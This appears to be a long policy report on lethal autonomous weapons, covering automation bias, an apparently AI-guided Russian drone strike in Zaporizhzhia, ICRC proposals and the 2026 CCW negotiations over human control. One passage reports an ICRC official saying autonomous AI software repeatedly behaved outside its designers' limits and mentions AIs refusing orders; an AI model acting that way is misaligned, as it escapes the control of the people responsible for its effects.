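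In 2005 a task force of the Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, criticised the Patriot's largely automatic operating protocol and the training that taught its crews to trust the software. It also noted that coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties during the main fighting, while the Patriots engaged nine ballistic missiles. If every sortie had passed one Patriot radar and the software had mistaken one aircraft in 10,000 for a missile, it would have produced about four false alarms alongside nine real ones. An operator who has learned that the software is nearly always right would be badly prepared for the false alarms.

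Psychologists use the term automation bias for this tendency to rely on an automated system despite evidence that it is unreliable or wrong in the case at hand. The Patriot incidents are consistent with automation bias, but they can't show how common it is or whether crews without automation would have done better.

Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn tested automation bias experimentally in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2024). Horowitz co-wrote the CNAS paper on meaningful human control and was later the Pentagon official responsible for the 2023 directive. They recruited a representative sample of 9,000 adults in nine countries and registered their hypotheses in advance. Participants identified aircraft as friendly or hostile. Some then received advice from a human analyst or an AI system and could change their answer.

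People with the least experience of AI were slightly inclined to distrust its advice. Those with a little knowledge relied on it too much, and this bias levelled off among the most knowledgeable. The difficulty of the task and people's confidence in themselves also affected how much they relied on the AI. If soldiers behave similarly, a short familiarisation course could make their supervision worse. It is very uncertain whether they would, because the participants were members of the public at a screen, with no lives at stake.

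In October 2026 the US Government Accountability Office, which audits the government for Congress, published a survey of officials from ten Pentagon AI projects, including some that identify targets automatically. KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) reports that officials from three of the ten projects did not know whether anyone would continuously monitor their system after deployment, although the Pentagon's guidelines encourage this. Four said that their project's requirements were not aligned with the guidelines. The survey covered only ten of the Pentagon's more than 300 AI projects, and some of the ten were at an early stage. Even so, a human on the loop needs the means to monitor the weapon, and projects should plan for this well before the weapon is built.

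### The petrol station in Zaporizhzhia

On 6 July 2026 a small Russian drone dived towards a petrol station in the Ukrainian city of Zaporizhzhia, hit a neighbouring building and exploded, killing a 19-year-old student and two men aged 41 and 48. The Insider's *Ukraine documents first civilian deaths caused by an experimental Russian AI-controlled drone* (2026) summarises a New York Times investigation published on 24 August. According to Ukrainian officers, drone experts and specialists who examined the wreckage, people had directed the drone to that station, and software was to choose the exact object to hit. Rzeczpospolita's *Rosja testuje nową broń AI. Są pierwsze ofiary*, a Polish account of the investigation, identifies the probable target as the station's propane tanks.

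The physical evidence is mainly a small computer, the Nvidia Jetson Orin, which is sold openly for a few hundred dollars. The newspaper's reporters saw two unexploded drones from earlier attacks that contained this computer. Nvidia confirmed that a device in a photograph was its product and described it as civilian. The Ukrainian specialists also found no antennas for remote control, but Rzeczpospolita points out that this alone would prove little, because a drone without antennas might be following a programmed route.

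The software is stronger evidence. Katola (2026) reports in *A Russian drone chose its own target and killed three* that the module was unencrypted and investigators could read its object-recognition code. The module also held images of the terrain, and the experts concluded from its contents that the system had been trained to recognise and attack particular objects, including propane tanks. The Ukrainian outlet Censor.net reports in *Російські дрони з ШІ самостійно обирають ціль* that earlier Russian drones had mostly used AI for the last stretch of the flight, after an operator had chosen the target. It says the new system was trialled between May and July.

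Several points about the 6 July strike remain uncertain. Glavcom's *Російський безпілотник зі штучним інтелектом убив трьох цивільних у Запоріжжі* quotes the New York Times as saying the computers were in the wreckage "from this and other attacks", whereas The Insider mentions them only in the remains of other drones. If The Insider is right, the case that the 6 July drone was autonomous depends partly on its similarity to those other drones. The findings come from Ukrainian officials and specialists, and Outlook India notes that Russia has not publicly confirmed them. Kateryna Bondar, an analyst at CSIS, said the strike would be the first documented case of its kind if the findings hold. In November, *U.N. talks seek to rein in 'killer robots'*, a report by the US broadcaster NPR carried by WGCU, still described the AI-assisted weapons used in Ukraine and Gaza as remotely controlled by humans.

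The people died because the drone hit a wall on its way, whatever its camera had recognised. So even if every finding is correct, the deaths don't show that the software chose badly. Operators had made the human choice earlier, when they sent an explosive drone to a petrol station in a city. If a person had confirmed the propane tanks on a screen, there would have been a human in the loop, but that would not have made the station a lawful target.

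The strike is also hard to classify. Meduza's *NYT* (2026) calls the drone "fully autonomous" in its headline, but under the Pentagon's definitions, its classification depends on what counts as the target. If the target was the station, the operators selected it and the software only found the aiming point, which makes the drone close to a semi-autonomous weapon. If the target was a propane tank, the software selected it and the drone was an autonomous weapon. Nobody was on the loop in either case, because the drone had no link to an operator.

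Ukraine has reportedly run experiments like Russia's. In an interview cited by Censor.net, its former defence minister Mykhailo Fedorov said the country had tested a fully autonomous system against fuel stores and military equipment in occupied Crimea, and that no civilians had died.

### Why the labels are not legal categories

Outlook India calls the three loop terms "not universally agreed legal classifications", and the definition used in the Geneva talks does not separate "on the loop" from "out of the loop". Under that definition, a weapon that chooses its own targets is autonomous whether or not somebody is watching. A ship's missile defence with an alert supervisor is therefore classed as autonomous, as is a munition that nobody can recall.

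The three labels describe only the moment of firing, but most of what international humanitarian law requires of a commander happens earlier. Humans are out of the loop when a loitering munition has no radio link, whether it is used over an empty desert or a town, though only the desert use is likely to be lawful. The labels can also suggest more human control than there is, because a person who fires whenever a bulb lights up still counts as in the loop, the most reassuring of the three.

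The label that fits a weapon can change with its operating rules. Just Security gives the example of the Altius, a drone made by the US company Anduril. It can reportedly carry out a whole attack by itself, but Anduril has marketed it with an "operator on the loop", and in 2023 the company's chief executive said that the operator made the final decision to engage. *Losing Humanity* reported that South Korea's SGR-1 sentry gun needed a human command to fire, but an engineering journal reported that it also had an automatic mode. An inspector could examine either weapon in a depot and establish what it can do, but not which setting a unit would choose in a war.

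A lost radio link can have the same effect as a changed setting. If the enemy jams the link to a supervised drone and the drone keeps attacking, the human who was on the loop is now out of it. The 2012 version of the Pentagon's directive partly addressed this by forbidding semi-autonomous weapons on unmanned platforms to pick new targets when communications failed. The 2023 version dropped that sentence, but it exempts semi-autonomous weapons from senior review only if they have no intended autonomous mode. Such cases are hard to settle afterwards, as happened in Libya. A 2021 report to the UN Security Council described Turkish Kargu-2 drones there as attacking without a data connection to their operators. Some analysts concluded that the drones were fully autonomous, but the manufacturer disputes this and says a human operator performs the strikes.

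Time alone can also blur the categories. In another of Just Security's examples, a brigade sends a swarm of drones against a tank formation that its reconnaissance detected 20 minutes earlier. The swarm is semi-autonomous at launch because the formation is a specific target group. By the time the swarm arrives, the tanks have scattered and, at 40 km/h, could be anywhere within about 13 km of their original position, an area of more than 500 square kilometres. If the drones search that area for tanks that supposedly belonged to the formation, it is doubtful that the operator's original choice still covers what they hit.

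It may be unclear which machine the label should describe. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* argues that software that combines sensor data, selects targets and decides when to strike is itself a weapon system. A drone would count as having a human in the loop if an operator approved every launch, even if that software had already chosen the target and the time.

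## What does the Red Cross ask for?

The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) has called for international limits on autonomous weapons since 2015, but for six years it left open whether those limits should be law, policy or shared practice. On 12 May 2021, the ICRC (2021) asked states for legally binding rules that would ban autonomous weapons whose effects people cannot predict and those that target people, and restrict all others. The restrictions would limit the types of target, the duration, area and scale of an operation, and the situations in which armed forces may use the weapon. People would also have to supervise the weapon and be able to intervene and deactivate it in time. Delegates call this combination of bans and restrictions a two-tier approach.

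The Red Cross makes all these requests because the user of an autonomous weapon does not know exactly what it will hit, or when or where. Paul Scharre of CNAS told Defense One (2021) that the Red Cross's position was nuanced and drew on both campaign groups, some of which wanted a total ban, and the US government, which had pushed for compliance with existing law. He thought many states would be guided by the position and then argue about what "unpredictable" means.

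### Weapons that nobody can predict

Customary law already forbids weapons that nobody can direct at a specific military objective, or whose effects nobody can limit as the law requires. The ICRC argues in its December 2025 position paper that this ban covers an autonomous weapon if its user cannot understand, predict and explain what it does, because the user would be firing blind. A crew that drops a laser-guided bomb must know that smoke can interfere with the laser. The user of an autonomous weapon would likewise have to know how its sensors work, what is in its target profile, what errors it tends to make and how it reacts when the enemy tries to deceive it.

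A weapon can fail this test because of its design, for example if machine learning alters its behaviour during an attack. It can also fail because of where someone uses it. A munition that recognises one type of troop carrier may be predictable in a desert, but using it where civilian vehicles are likely to set it off would be an indiscriminate attack.

Swarms particularly worry the ICRC. Drones that react to one another can behave in ways that nobody programmed, so engineers can describe a complex swarm's behaviour only in probabilities. The ICRC finds it difficult to accept that a commander could reasonably anticipate the effects on that basis. This argument is a little too broad, since gunners also use probabilities to estimate where their shells will land. The difference is probably that tests on a firing range show fairly well how shells will scatter in battle, whereas a swarm's behaviour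 depends on surroundings that the tests may not have included.

It is also unclear how much machine learning the ban would cover. The ICRC's *Joint call by the United Nations Secretary-General*, an appeal from October 2023, describes machine learning as "fundamentally unpredictable software which writes itself" and calls it unacceptably dangerous to let such software control autonomous weapons. The 2025 paper lists weapons with machine learning only as likely examples of unpredictable ones. Engineers could train a weapon's image recogniser, freeze it before launch and test it thoroughly, and still be unable to explain why it picked one vehicle over another. The appeal's wording would rule that weapon out. Under the 2025 paper, a government could argue that the tests made the weapon predictable enough, though it would have trouble meeting the requirement to explain.

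According to HeadTopics, the ICRC's Laurent Gisel said in November 2026 that autonomous AI software had repeatedly behaved well outside the limits its designers set, and he warned against building such agents into weapons. Of the ICRC's proposals, a ban on unpredictable weapons comes closest to addressing an AI that refuses orders, but it would help only if the weapon's reviewers noticed the problem before anyone used it.

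### Weapons that target people

The ICRC's legal argument for banning anti-personnel autonomous weapons is that the law protects people for reasons that sensors measure badly. A civilian who steals weapons from a military base for personal gain keeps the law's protection, but one who steals them to help the enemy loses it while doing so, and a camera would record the same theft in both cases. States also disagree about what a white flag means. Belgium and France treat it as surrender, while Canada and the United States treat it as a wish to negotiate. A sensor may also fail to recognise a wounded soldier, who may lie unconscious, gesture incoherently from pain, or move towards the enemy's lines to get medical care.

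A soldier may also surrender between the weapon's activation and its attack. The weapon would have to recognise the surrender by itself, and the ICRC doubts that a general target profile could cover all the ways people give up or fall wounded. Swarms of such weapons could strike one helpless soldier after another. The ICRC warns that this might violate the rule against denying quarter, which forbids fighting on the basis that there will be no survivors.

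The ICRC's ethical argument would apply even to a weapon that made no mistakes. It holds that a decision to kill requires a person who deliberates, bears moral responsibility and recognises the target's human dignity, and that matching sensor data to a profile involves none of this. A person may also choose not to shoot when the law would permit it. Article 36's *Targeting people* (2019) argued for a ban on targeting people with autonomous weapons two years before the ICRC did.

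The ethical argument covers more weapons than the ban does. A munition that homes in on the shape of a tank will probably kill the crew, but the ban would allow it because its target profile describes a tank. The legal argument partly justifies this difference, since a tank's legal status is less likely to change than a person's, but the argument from dignity doesn't justify it, because the crew also die as a result of a machine process. The ICRC accepts that its ethical concerns apply to all autonomous weapons that endanger people, and says only that they are most acute when people are the target. The 1997 mine treaty is a precedent for this distinction, since it bans mines that a person sets off but allows anti-vehicle mines.

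Autonomous weapons could also be misused outside war. Human rights law lets police use force only when absolutely necessary and as a last resort, and a weapon that fires at whatever resembles a person could hardly comply. Gisel expects that if anyone develops anti-personnel autonomous weapons, terrorist groups, criminal organisations and repressive governments will certainly use them. That seems plausible because drones and small computers have become so cheap, though a treaty among states would restrain governments more than terrorists.

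### Would the ban give up weapons that are better than soldiers?

Some supporters of autonomous weapons claim that they would be more accurate than other weapons and would comply with the law better than people do. If they are right, a ban would lead to more civilian deaths. In a hypothetical example, soldiers clearing a town kill 1,000 people, including 30 civilians by mistake, while a machine would have killed only 20 civilians. A ban on the machine would then have led to ten more civilian deaths.

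In its 2021 background paper, the ICRC argues that it is wrong to compare people with machines, because people are responsible for using both autonomous and other weapons. It would instead compare people who fire at targets they have chosen with people who release a weapon against targets they have not specifically chosen. It argues that autonomy makes attacks less accurate, because the user knows less about the eventual target and decides in more general terms.

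That claim is too strong as it stands. A frightened soldier may choose the wrong target, or may miss. People would have to measure how often soldiers and machines would make mistakes in the same streets, and the ICRC gives no figures for either.

The ICRC's better reply is that limits on autonomous weapons do not stop armed forces from using new technology to improve accuracy. Soldiers could still have software that steadies their aim or warns them of children in a building, as long as a person chose each human target. They would lose the ability to attack people when jamming has cut the radio link, when there are too many targets for the available operators, or when events move too fast for them. These are real military losses, but they have little to do with sparing civilians. If autonomous weapons ever proved safer than soldiers with the best software, in tests that included surrendering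 and wounded people, the case for the ban would rest on the ethical argument, and governments would have to weigh that argument against the lives the weapons could save.

### Yesterday's bus

The ICRC would allow other autonomous weapons to attack only objects that are military by nature. Under international humanitarian law, an object is a lawful target if it contributes to military action by its nature, location, purpose or use, and if destroying it would offer a definite military advantage in the circumstances at the time. Tanks, warships and military radars are military by nature. A hill may contribute by its location, a bridge that enemy forces are about to cross by its purpose, and a hotel where troops are staying by its use.

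The ICRC's *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) gives the example of a civilian bus that temporarily carries military personnel. The bus may have been a lawful target yesterday if soldiers were riding in it, but it is protected again if it is taking people to work today. Like the utility truck mentioned earlier, it would fit the same target profile on both days. Someone therefore has to find out who is on board, and in case of doubt such an object is presumed to be civilian under Additional Protocol I. Objects that are targets because of their intended future use are harder still to identify, because someone has to judge what the enemy intends to do.

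A tank is safer to target in this sense because it does not go back to civilian use overnight and few civilian vehicles resemble one. Some risk remains, because a tank may be next to a clinic and, as Gisel pointed out, a radar may be on a structure that civilians also use.

The restriction would also have a military disadvantage. An army could not send autonomous weapons against requisitioned lorries carrying ammunition to the front, even on a road that civilians had abandoned months before. It would have to attack the lorries with weapons whose targets a person selects.

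### Control without a veto on every strike

The ICRC wants the limits on time, area, scale and situation to keep the possible strikes few enough for the commander to judge them all in advance. Judging them is especially hard in cities, because damage to infrastructure can harm people far from the explosion. The ICRC would therefore keep autonomous weapons out of places with civilians or civilian objects. It does not give numbers for the other limits, so negotiators would still have to decide whether two hours or 100 square kilometres is too much.

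The radar-hunting munition from the earlier example would meet part of this standard, because its targets are military by nature and it can strike only once. The ICRC's rules might allow its use over an empty desert, even though nobody approves its final dive. The ICRC's 2025 paper discusses a similar weapon, in a case where a force launches loitering munitions against radars as part of an attack on a whole air-defence system. According to the paper, the commander may consider what each strike contributes to that larger attack when judging proportionality, as long as the larger attack has defined limits.

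The ICRC wants people to control a weapon's effects, but does not ask that a person approve or veto every strike. Gisel said that the goal was not to ban every weapon with some form of automation. The 2025 paper requires that people be able to supervise the weapon, intervene and deactivate it "to the maximum extent feasible". If that is not feasible, the weapon must have an effective way of destroying or neutralising itself, with a backup that deactivates it once it no longer serves its military purpose. States agreed to a similar rule in 1907, that certain naval mines must become harmless if their users lost control of them.

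The exception for feasibility is a weak point because a government could design a munition without a radio link, or one that acts too fast for anyone to follow, and then claim that supervision was not feasible. The ICRC tries to prevent this by insisting that a self-deactivation mechanism, which cannot stop a mistaken strike before its timer runs out, does not by itself satisfy the duty to take precautions. That duty may require the commander to choose a different weapon.

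Civilian industry is stricter about human control. In a working paper for the expert group, the ICRC (2019) pointed out that standards for industrial robots, aircraft autopilots and self-driving cars already set stringent requirements for human supervision, intervention and deactivation, or for a fail-safe. No enemy is trying to jam or deceive those machines, so supervision is easier to provide but also less necessary.

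### What the Red Cross wanted from the 2026 draft

In June 2026 the ICRC (2026) urged states to strengthen the rolling text (the series of drafts by the expert group's chair) and to use the Review Conference in November to launch negotiations on a new protocol. In its working paper, published on 28 August, a week before the expert group adopted its set of elements, the ICRC called the July 2026 draft a strong and sufficient basis for negotiating a binding treaty and asked delegations not to weaken several parts of it.

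The ICRC wanted to keep the characterisation of LAWS, on which every other provision depended. It also wanted to keep the prohibitions, in particular the ban on using LAWS if nobody can anticipate and limit their effects in an attack as the law requires. It wanted the same for the requirement of human judgement and control, including the four practical measures that spelled it out, and for the rules covering the weapon's whole life cycle, which included testing in realistic and varied environments. The life-cycle rules once again required LAWS to be predictable, reliable, traceable and explainable. Human Rights Watch had criticised the deletion of this requirement in January.

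The draft did not ban targeting people. It also no longer limited targets to military objectives by nature, as the May and December 2025 versions had. The ICRC proposed two additions to fill these gaps.

Its first addition would prohibit the development and use of LAWS that are "triggered by the presence, proximity or contact of one or more persons" or whose target profile otherwise represents a person. The quoted words closely follow the definition of an anti-personnel mine. The clause about target profiles would cover a drone that searches for a human outline or a particular face. The ban would apply to a weapon's use as well as its design, so an army could not buy an anti-tank munition and later load it with a profile of a soldier.

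The other addition reads, "That the use of LAWS is restricted to military objectives by nature." The ICRC did not propose a separate clause to keep these weapons away from civilians, although it had asked for that limit in 2021 and 2025.

The ICRC described its additions as indispensable to a future treaty but did not make them a condition for starting negotiations. That may have reduced the pressure on governments to accept them in September. But any delegation could block the whole text under the consensus rule, and the ICRC was anxious that three years of drafting not be wasted.

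### The 2026 deadline

In a joint appeal in October 2023, ICRC President Mirjana Spoljaric and UN Secretary-General António Guterres called on world leaders to start negotiating a binding treaty and finish by 2026 (UN News, *UN and Red Cross call for restrictions on autonomous weapon systems*, 2023). They described the autonomous targeting of humans by machines as a moral line that the world must not cross.

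A month later, the 2026 deadline was already at risk because the CCW's parties told the expert group only to formulate elements of an instrument. To conclude a treaty by then, governments would have had to draft those elements much faster or negotiate elsewhere.

Guterres and Spoljaric renewed the appeal on 25 August 2026, now saying that the world was "dangerously close to crossing a moral red line". A UN spokesperson read the appeal out at that day's UN Geneva (2026) press briefing. *Autonomous weapon controls*, from the UN's broadcast service UNOG Newsroom, mentioned what it called unconfirmed reports that armed forces were already using fully autonomous drones on the battlefield. The appeal still did not seek a blanket ban, as Associated Press' *UN and Red Cross step up call for international rules* (2026) noted.

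In the full text, which the ICRC published, the two leaders urged states to begin negotiations immediately but set no new deadline for finishing them. In November the CCW's parties gave themselves two more years without committing to a binding result, according to ABC Color's *CICR lamenta falta de consenso para negociar acuerdo vinculante de armas autónomas* (2026). After that decision, a treaty could no longer be finished by the end of 2026.

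## What did the expert group agree about human control between 2023 and 2026?

The expert group reached two sets of conclusions about the human role before it was asked to draft rules. In 2019 it agreed on 11 guiding principles, including that human responsibility for decisions on the use of weapon systems "must be retained". In *Principles for the Combat Employment of Weapon Systems with Autonomous Functionalities*, Work (2021) presented this as common ground in talks that still lacked an agreed definition of LAWS. The principles referred loosely to "human-machine interaction", which could take place at any stage of a weapon's life, and did not require people to control each weapon. The group's May 2023 conclusions were more practical. According to Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems adopts 2023 report* (2023), the group concluded that states should limit the types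 of target and the duration and scope of operations, and should train the people who use the weapons.

### The mandate and the rolling text

In November 2023 the CCW's parties asked the expert group for something closer to a legal text, a "set of elements of an instrument", without specifying what kind of instrument it would be. The chair read out the full mandate on 31 August 2026, according to the transcript in United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026). The mandate also covered "other possible measures" and required the group to take account of the CCW's existing protocols and governments' own proposals. Governments that wanted a treaty could cite the protocols, which are binding, while those that did not could cite the "other possible measures".

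Over three years, Robert in den Bosch, the Dutch disarmament ambassador, chaired 30 days of formal meetings and many informal consultations. He repeatedly revised the rolling text in response to delegations' comments. Early on, after the August 2024 session, Varella (2024) wrote in *CCW Report, Vol. 12, No. 3* that the group "couldn't be further away" from a meaningful outcome.

The United Nations publishes transcripts of the group's meetings, but it makes them by automatic speech recognition and does not treat them as official records. They contain obvious mistakes, such as a reference by the chair to "controlling human judgment", where he almost certainly said "control and human judgment". The transcripts are good evidence of the positions delegations took, but weaker evidence of their exact wording.

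### The drafts up to July 2026

The Congressional Research Service (2025), which prepares briefings for the US Congress, reports that the group had provisionally reached consensus on a characterisation of LAWS by November 2024. The characterisation covered an "integrated combination" of weapons and components that could "identify and/or select" targets and engage them. But the December 2025 draft opens with a warning that nothing had consensus until everything did, and delegations were still changing the characterisation in the last week.

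The next stage of the talks centred on the phrase "context-appropriate human judgement and control". Reaching Critical Will's *Documents from the 2025 CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2025) includes a background paper on the phrase submitted by the chair. Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 4* records that delegations were still debating what it meant in September 2025. The phrase was still in the draft in March 2026, according to The Straits Times' *Progress on rules for lethal autonomous weapons urgently needed*.

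The drafts of March and May 2025 also restricted LAWS to targets that are military objectives by nature, such as tanks and warships. Stop Killer Robots (2025) welcomed the March version as an attempt to deal with weapons that target people, but wanted an explicit rule on them. It argued that recognising a lawful human target would be far harder for a machine than recognising a tank or a munitions store.

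The December 2025 draft by the GGE on LAWS set out the human-control provision in detail, though governments adopted a different version nine months later. The draft provision began by describing human judgement and control as "needed" to ensure that the use and effects of LAWS complied with international law, particularly the rules on distinction, proportionality and precautions. This made human control a means of obeying the law. A government confident that its weapon complied could therefore argue that it already had enough control, and the ICRC's objection to machines deciding to kill would carry little weight.

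The draft then listed measures that states "should" take. They should operate LAWS under a responsible chain of command, have a human assess the legal obligations and pay due regard to ethical considerations. The people responsible should be able to anticipate and control the weapon's effects, aided by limits on target types, duration, area and the number of engagements. States should also confine the weapon to a defined perimeter and to "military objects". Other clauses covered deactivation and changes to the mission parameters.

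The draft set no numerical values for these limits. A commander who sends a munition to hunt for radars over 100 square kilometres for two hours has limited the area and the duration, and the munition can strike only once. That commander would formally have done much of what the draft recommended, whether the area was desert or suburb. The two cases differ in whether the commander could anticipate the effects, so the clause on anticipating effects would have mattered most.

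The term "military objects" was also looser than "military objectives by nature". The bus in the ICRC's example could arguably count as a military object while it was carrying soldiers. The ICRC nevertheless cited the December draft as an example of the restriction it wanted restored.

In June 2026 the chair circulated a new version of the elements, and on 7 July he included it among the conclusions in a draft of the group's final report. According to a United Nations transcript, he had considered attaching the elements as an annex instead, as the group had done with the guiding principles in 2019.

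The July draft restored the requirement of predictability and explainability but dropped the limit on targets to military objectives by nature. Human Rights Watch's *Convention on Conventional Weapons Group of Governmental Experts* (2026), a statement of 1 September, urged governments to adopt the draft as it stood or strengthen it, arguing that anything less would undo their progress. Governments weakened the draft within four days. The table shows what happened to the main provisions.

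| Provision | Drafts from 2024 to July 2026 | August and September 2026 | Result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Human-control phrase | "Context-appropriate human judgement and control" | "Control and human judgement" | Softened |
| Law that the use of LAWS must respect | International law, in particular IHL | International law applicable in armed conflict | Softened |
| Limit to military objectives by nature | In the drafts of March and May 2025, "military objects" in December, gone by July | The ICRC asked for its return | Cut |
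| Predictability, reliability, traceability and explainability | Omitted in December 2025, restored by July 2026 | Removed before adoption | Cut |
| Regard for ethical considerations | In the drafts of December 2025 and July 2026 | Removed before adoption | Cut |
| No making, stockpiling or transfer of LAWS that cannot be used lawfully | In the drafts of December 2025 and July 2026 | Removed on 3 September | Cut |
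| Special treatment of a "specific group of targets" | Not in the December 2025 draft | In paragraph 25 | Added |

### Which weapons the adopted text covers

Paragraph 25 of the adopted report (CCW/GGE.1/2026/3) characterises LAWS in one long sentence. In *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (EJIL: Talk!, October 2026), the international lawyer Aurel Sari analyses it part by part. He calls it a mixed success because it describes these weapons in detail but leaves important questions open.

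The sentence starts with "one or more weapons and technological components operating together". Earlier versions required the components to be integrated, and one quoted by Sari (2026) referred to "functionally integrated technological components". Sari reads this as meaning that a component belonged to the weapon system only if the weapon needed it to work. A military weather station that sends data to a missile battery would not have counted, because the battery can fire without it. "Operating together" is less strict. In a network, one sensor may detect a possible target, another may confirm it and any of several launchers may fire, and these roles can change from minute to minute. The chair said that the new wording meant the same as the old and only avoided terms that delegations understood differently, but Sari doubts this. If he is right, it may be impossible to say before an attack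 which machines make up the autonomous weapon.

The next words are "is capable of". According to an unofficial United Nations transcript, the chair recorded on the afternoon of 4 September that the group understood them to refer to what a system can do, regardless of its purpose or primary function. The group had considered but not adopted proposals based on purpose.

This choice solves a practical problem. If weapons are classified by what they can do, a sentry gun with both manual and automatic modes is a lethal autonomous weapon system whichever mode a unit uses in war.

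Sari points out that the same test could count a sensor that is not itself a weapon as part of one, simply because it could feed data to a targeting network that includes an autonomous weapon. States might then have to give the sensor a legal review under Article 36 of Additional Protocol I. He doesn't think this breadth is necessarily a flaw, but finds it unclear whether governments intended it.

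Under the adopted sentence, the system must be capable of "identifying, selecting, and engaging a target". The November 2024 text used "and/or", so a weapon could qualify if it could do either of the first two. Because all three are now required, the dispute over "identify" remains open, and a weapon that only chooses among targets people have already identified might still not qualify. The radar-hunting munition would be hard to exclude on that ground, since it has to recognise a radar signal before it can dive on the source.

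A LAWS must also be able to do this "in a way that results in loss of life". The December draft did not have these words in its main sentence, and stated separately that a LAWS used only to destroy objects or cause injury is still a LAWS. The chair explained that "is capable of" also applies to the new words, so the weapon need only be able to kill. For example, a warship's missile defence system appears to meet this condition if it can shoot down a crewed aircraft, even when it is used only against missiles.

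The last condition is that all this can happen "without intervention by a human being operating the system". In December the sentence had referred to intervention "in the execution of these tasks", meaning identifying, selecting and engaging. The adopted wording refers instead to the person operating the system, who may be hard to identify in a network whose parts keep changing. An analyst at a distant headquarters who confirms a target has intervened in some sense, but may not be operating the drone that strikes.

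Delegations also asked what "specific group of targets" meant in one of the subparagraphs. The chair had suggested adding the word "specific", and Nigeria supported him on 31 August, according to another United Nations transcript. On 4 September, the chair explained that it meant a group that the people planning, deciding on or carrying out the attack have determined themselves, such as a particular formation. If they name only a category of targets, and the weapon selects which objects in that category to attack, it is still a LAWS. This implies that a weapon sent against a specific group is not a LAWS. The Pentagon similarly counts weapons aimed at "specific target groups" as semi-autonomous.

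Suppose a commander orders the radar-hunting munition to attack the three radars that reconnaissance found that morning. A government could argue that these radars are a specific group, so the munition is not a LAWS on this mission and none of the elements on human judgement applies to it. If the order is to attack any air-defence radar in the area, the munition is a LAWS, although its software and flight are the same. The chair's reading of "is capable of" supports treating the munition as a LAWS on both missions, because it can always choose among radars, whatever its orders. He told delegations to read the provisions together and consistently, but that instruction does not explain how a test based on what a weapon can do fits with an exception based on its orders. This problem seems more likely to cause future disputes than the weather station.

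### Prohibitions that restate the law

The December 2025 draft prohibited using lethal autonomous weapons systems (LAWS) that by nature cause superfluous injury or unnecessary suffering, are inherently indiscriminate or cannot otherwise comply with international humanitarian law (IHL). It also prohibited using LAWS if nobody could anticipate and limit their effects in an attack as IHL requires, and directing them at civilians or civilian objects. In its comments on the July draft, the ICRC treated the prohibitions as essential. Human Rights Watch describes the adopted text more briefly, as including restrictions on systems that cannot comply with the law.

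The prohibitions cover only what is already illegal with any weapon, so they would not make any lawful weapon unlawful. They may still be useful, because they would give military lawyers a text that applies existing rules to autonomous weapons by name. The ban on unpredictable effects depended heavily on the separate requirement that LAWS be predictable and explainable. The ICRC had argued that the two provisions together made the general ban on indiscriminate attacks something armies could apply. Without the requirement, commanders must still be able to anticipate a weapon's effects, but they have less guidance on what evidence would be enough.

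Under the December and July drafts, states were also to refrain from manufacturing, acquiring, stockpiling or transferring LAWS that could not be used in compliance with IHL. The December draft made an exception for small numbers kept for training and countermeasures. The chair removed this paragraph on 3 September, so the prohibitions cover use but not production or export. According to the United Nations transcript, he explained that some delegations rejected "shall" as treaty language, while "should" might weaken obligations that states already had. He suggested that the matter could return in future negotiations. Austria and Brazil regretted the deletion, and Armenia wanted a reference to the risks of transferring such weapons.

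### From "human judgement and control" to "control and human judgement"

On 11 August 2026 the chair circulated additional suggestions meant to bring delegations closer together. One changed "human judgement and control" to "control and human judgment", so that "human" no longer modified "control". Under the new wording, software could provide the control, for example through a virtual fence that a munition cannot cross, while people supplied the judgement beforehand.

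Israel wanted the change largely for this reason. According to the United Nations transcript of the debate, its delegate said that the old phrase, read as a single concept, encouraged readers to assume ongoing human control over the weapon's operation. Israel held that people can exercise judgement through the system's design, its operating limits, the mission plan and the decision to activate it. The United Kingdom also supported the new word order, and argued that human mechanisms of control are only one part of what the law may require. Portugal had insisted that control must be inherently human, and Human Rights Watch asked for "human" to apply to both words. Greece and Canada preferred the old phrase but accepted the new one, Canada on condition that the paragraph keep its second part, on the human role in deciding how much control an attack needs.

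The August wording also let people exercise control "directly or indirectly". Bangladesh worried that human involvement would become remote or procedural. The word "indirectly" alone would not rule out an army setting a munition's limits at the factory and never looking at the battlefield.

A competing proposal, apparently from Ireland, would have required people to remain able to act on their judgement "throughout the operation of the system". Singapore objected that this implied constant human control, which contradicted the idea of autonomy. It cited air defence, where threats arrive within seconds and nobody could intervene meaningfully. The example is sound, as the calculation for ten missiles approaching one ship shows, but it only supports an exception for fast weapons, and Singapore used it against the whole requirement. A loitering munition that flies for two hours leaves plenty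 of time to intervene if it has a radio link, so a rule could have required that people be able to intervene wherever time allows.

The ICRC took a position between the two. Its delegate said that IHL requires people to control a weapon's effects in the circumstances of a specific attack, but does not necessarily demand direct control over the weapon. The ICRC considered this requirement existing law and the listed measures the minimum needed to comply with it. Canada considered the measures neither existing obligations nor a list that states had to carry out in full.

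A commander who sets a time limit but has no way of limiting the area would fail to meet the standard if every measure is required, but could argue that the time limit was enough if the measures are options to choose from. Bangladesh complained that expressions such as "can limit" and "taking into account" turned safeguards into options. The ICRC replied to those who wanted softer wording that some of the measures were already soft. With "can", a user must be able to limit an operation but need not do so. The ICRC also joined Portugal, Ireland and Egypt in asking to restore the number of engagements to the list, after the chair's suggestions had dropped it.

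Delegations also disagreed about which law human judgement was meant to uphold. Panama and Bangladesh wanted a reference to international law in general. Bangladesh mentioned human rights, state responsibility, international criminal law and the rules on when states may use force at all. Israel wanted to refer only to IHL, to avoid adding obligations from other fields of law. The chair resolved this by using wording from the preamble of the CCW, which every party has already accepted. When he presented the adopted report the following week, he said it required control and human judgement to ensure compliance with "international law applicable in armed conflict", according to the United Nations transcript.

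Human Rights Watch says the result narrows the scope from all international law to IHL alone. That may be a slight overstatement, because many lawyers hold that human rights law still applies in armed conflict. But the new wording does not clearly cover police use of autonomous weapons in peacetime, which is one of the uses the ICRC fears.

The adopted text requires "control and human judgement", without "meaningful" or "human" before "control". The word "meaningful" had disappeared from the drafts long before. UNODA (2026) lists a side event on 1 September with "the Retreat from 'Meaningful'" in its title.

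### The last two days

On Thursday 3 September, many delegations thought they had finished. South Korea said the group had reached its destination, and Canada and France could accept the text as it stood. Switzerland called it the minimum basis for moving forward and warned that further deletions could jeopardize the whole package. Brazil said any further dilution would be "untenable", according to the United Nations transcript.

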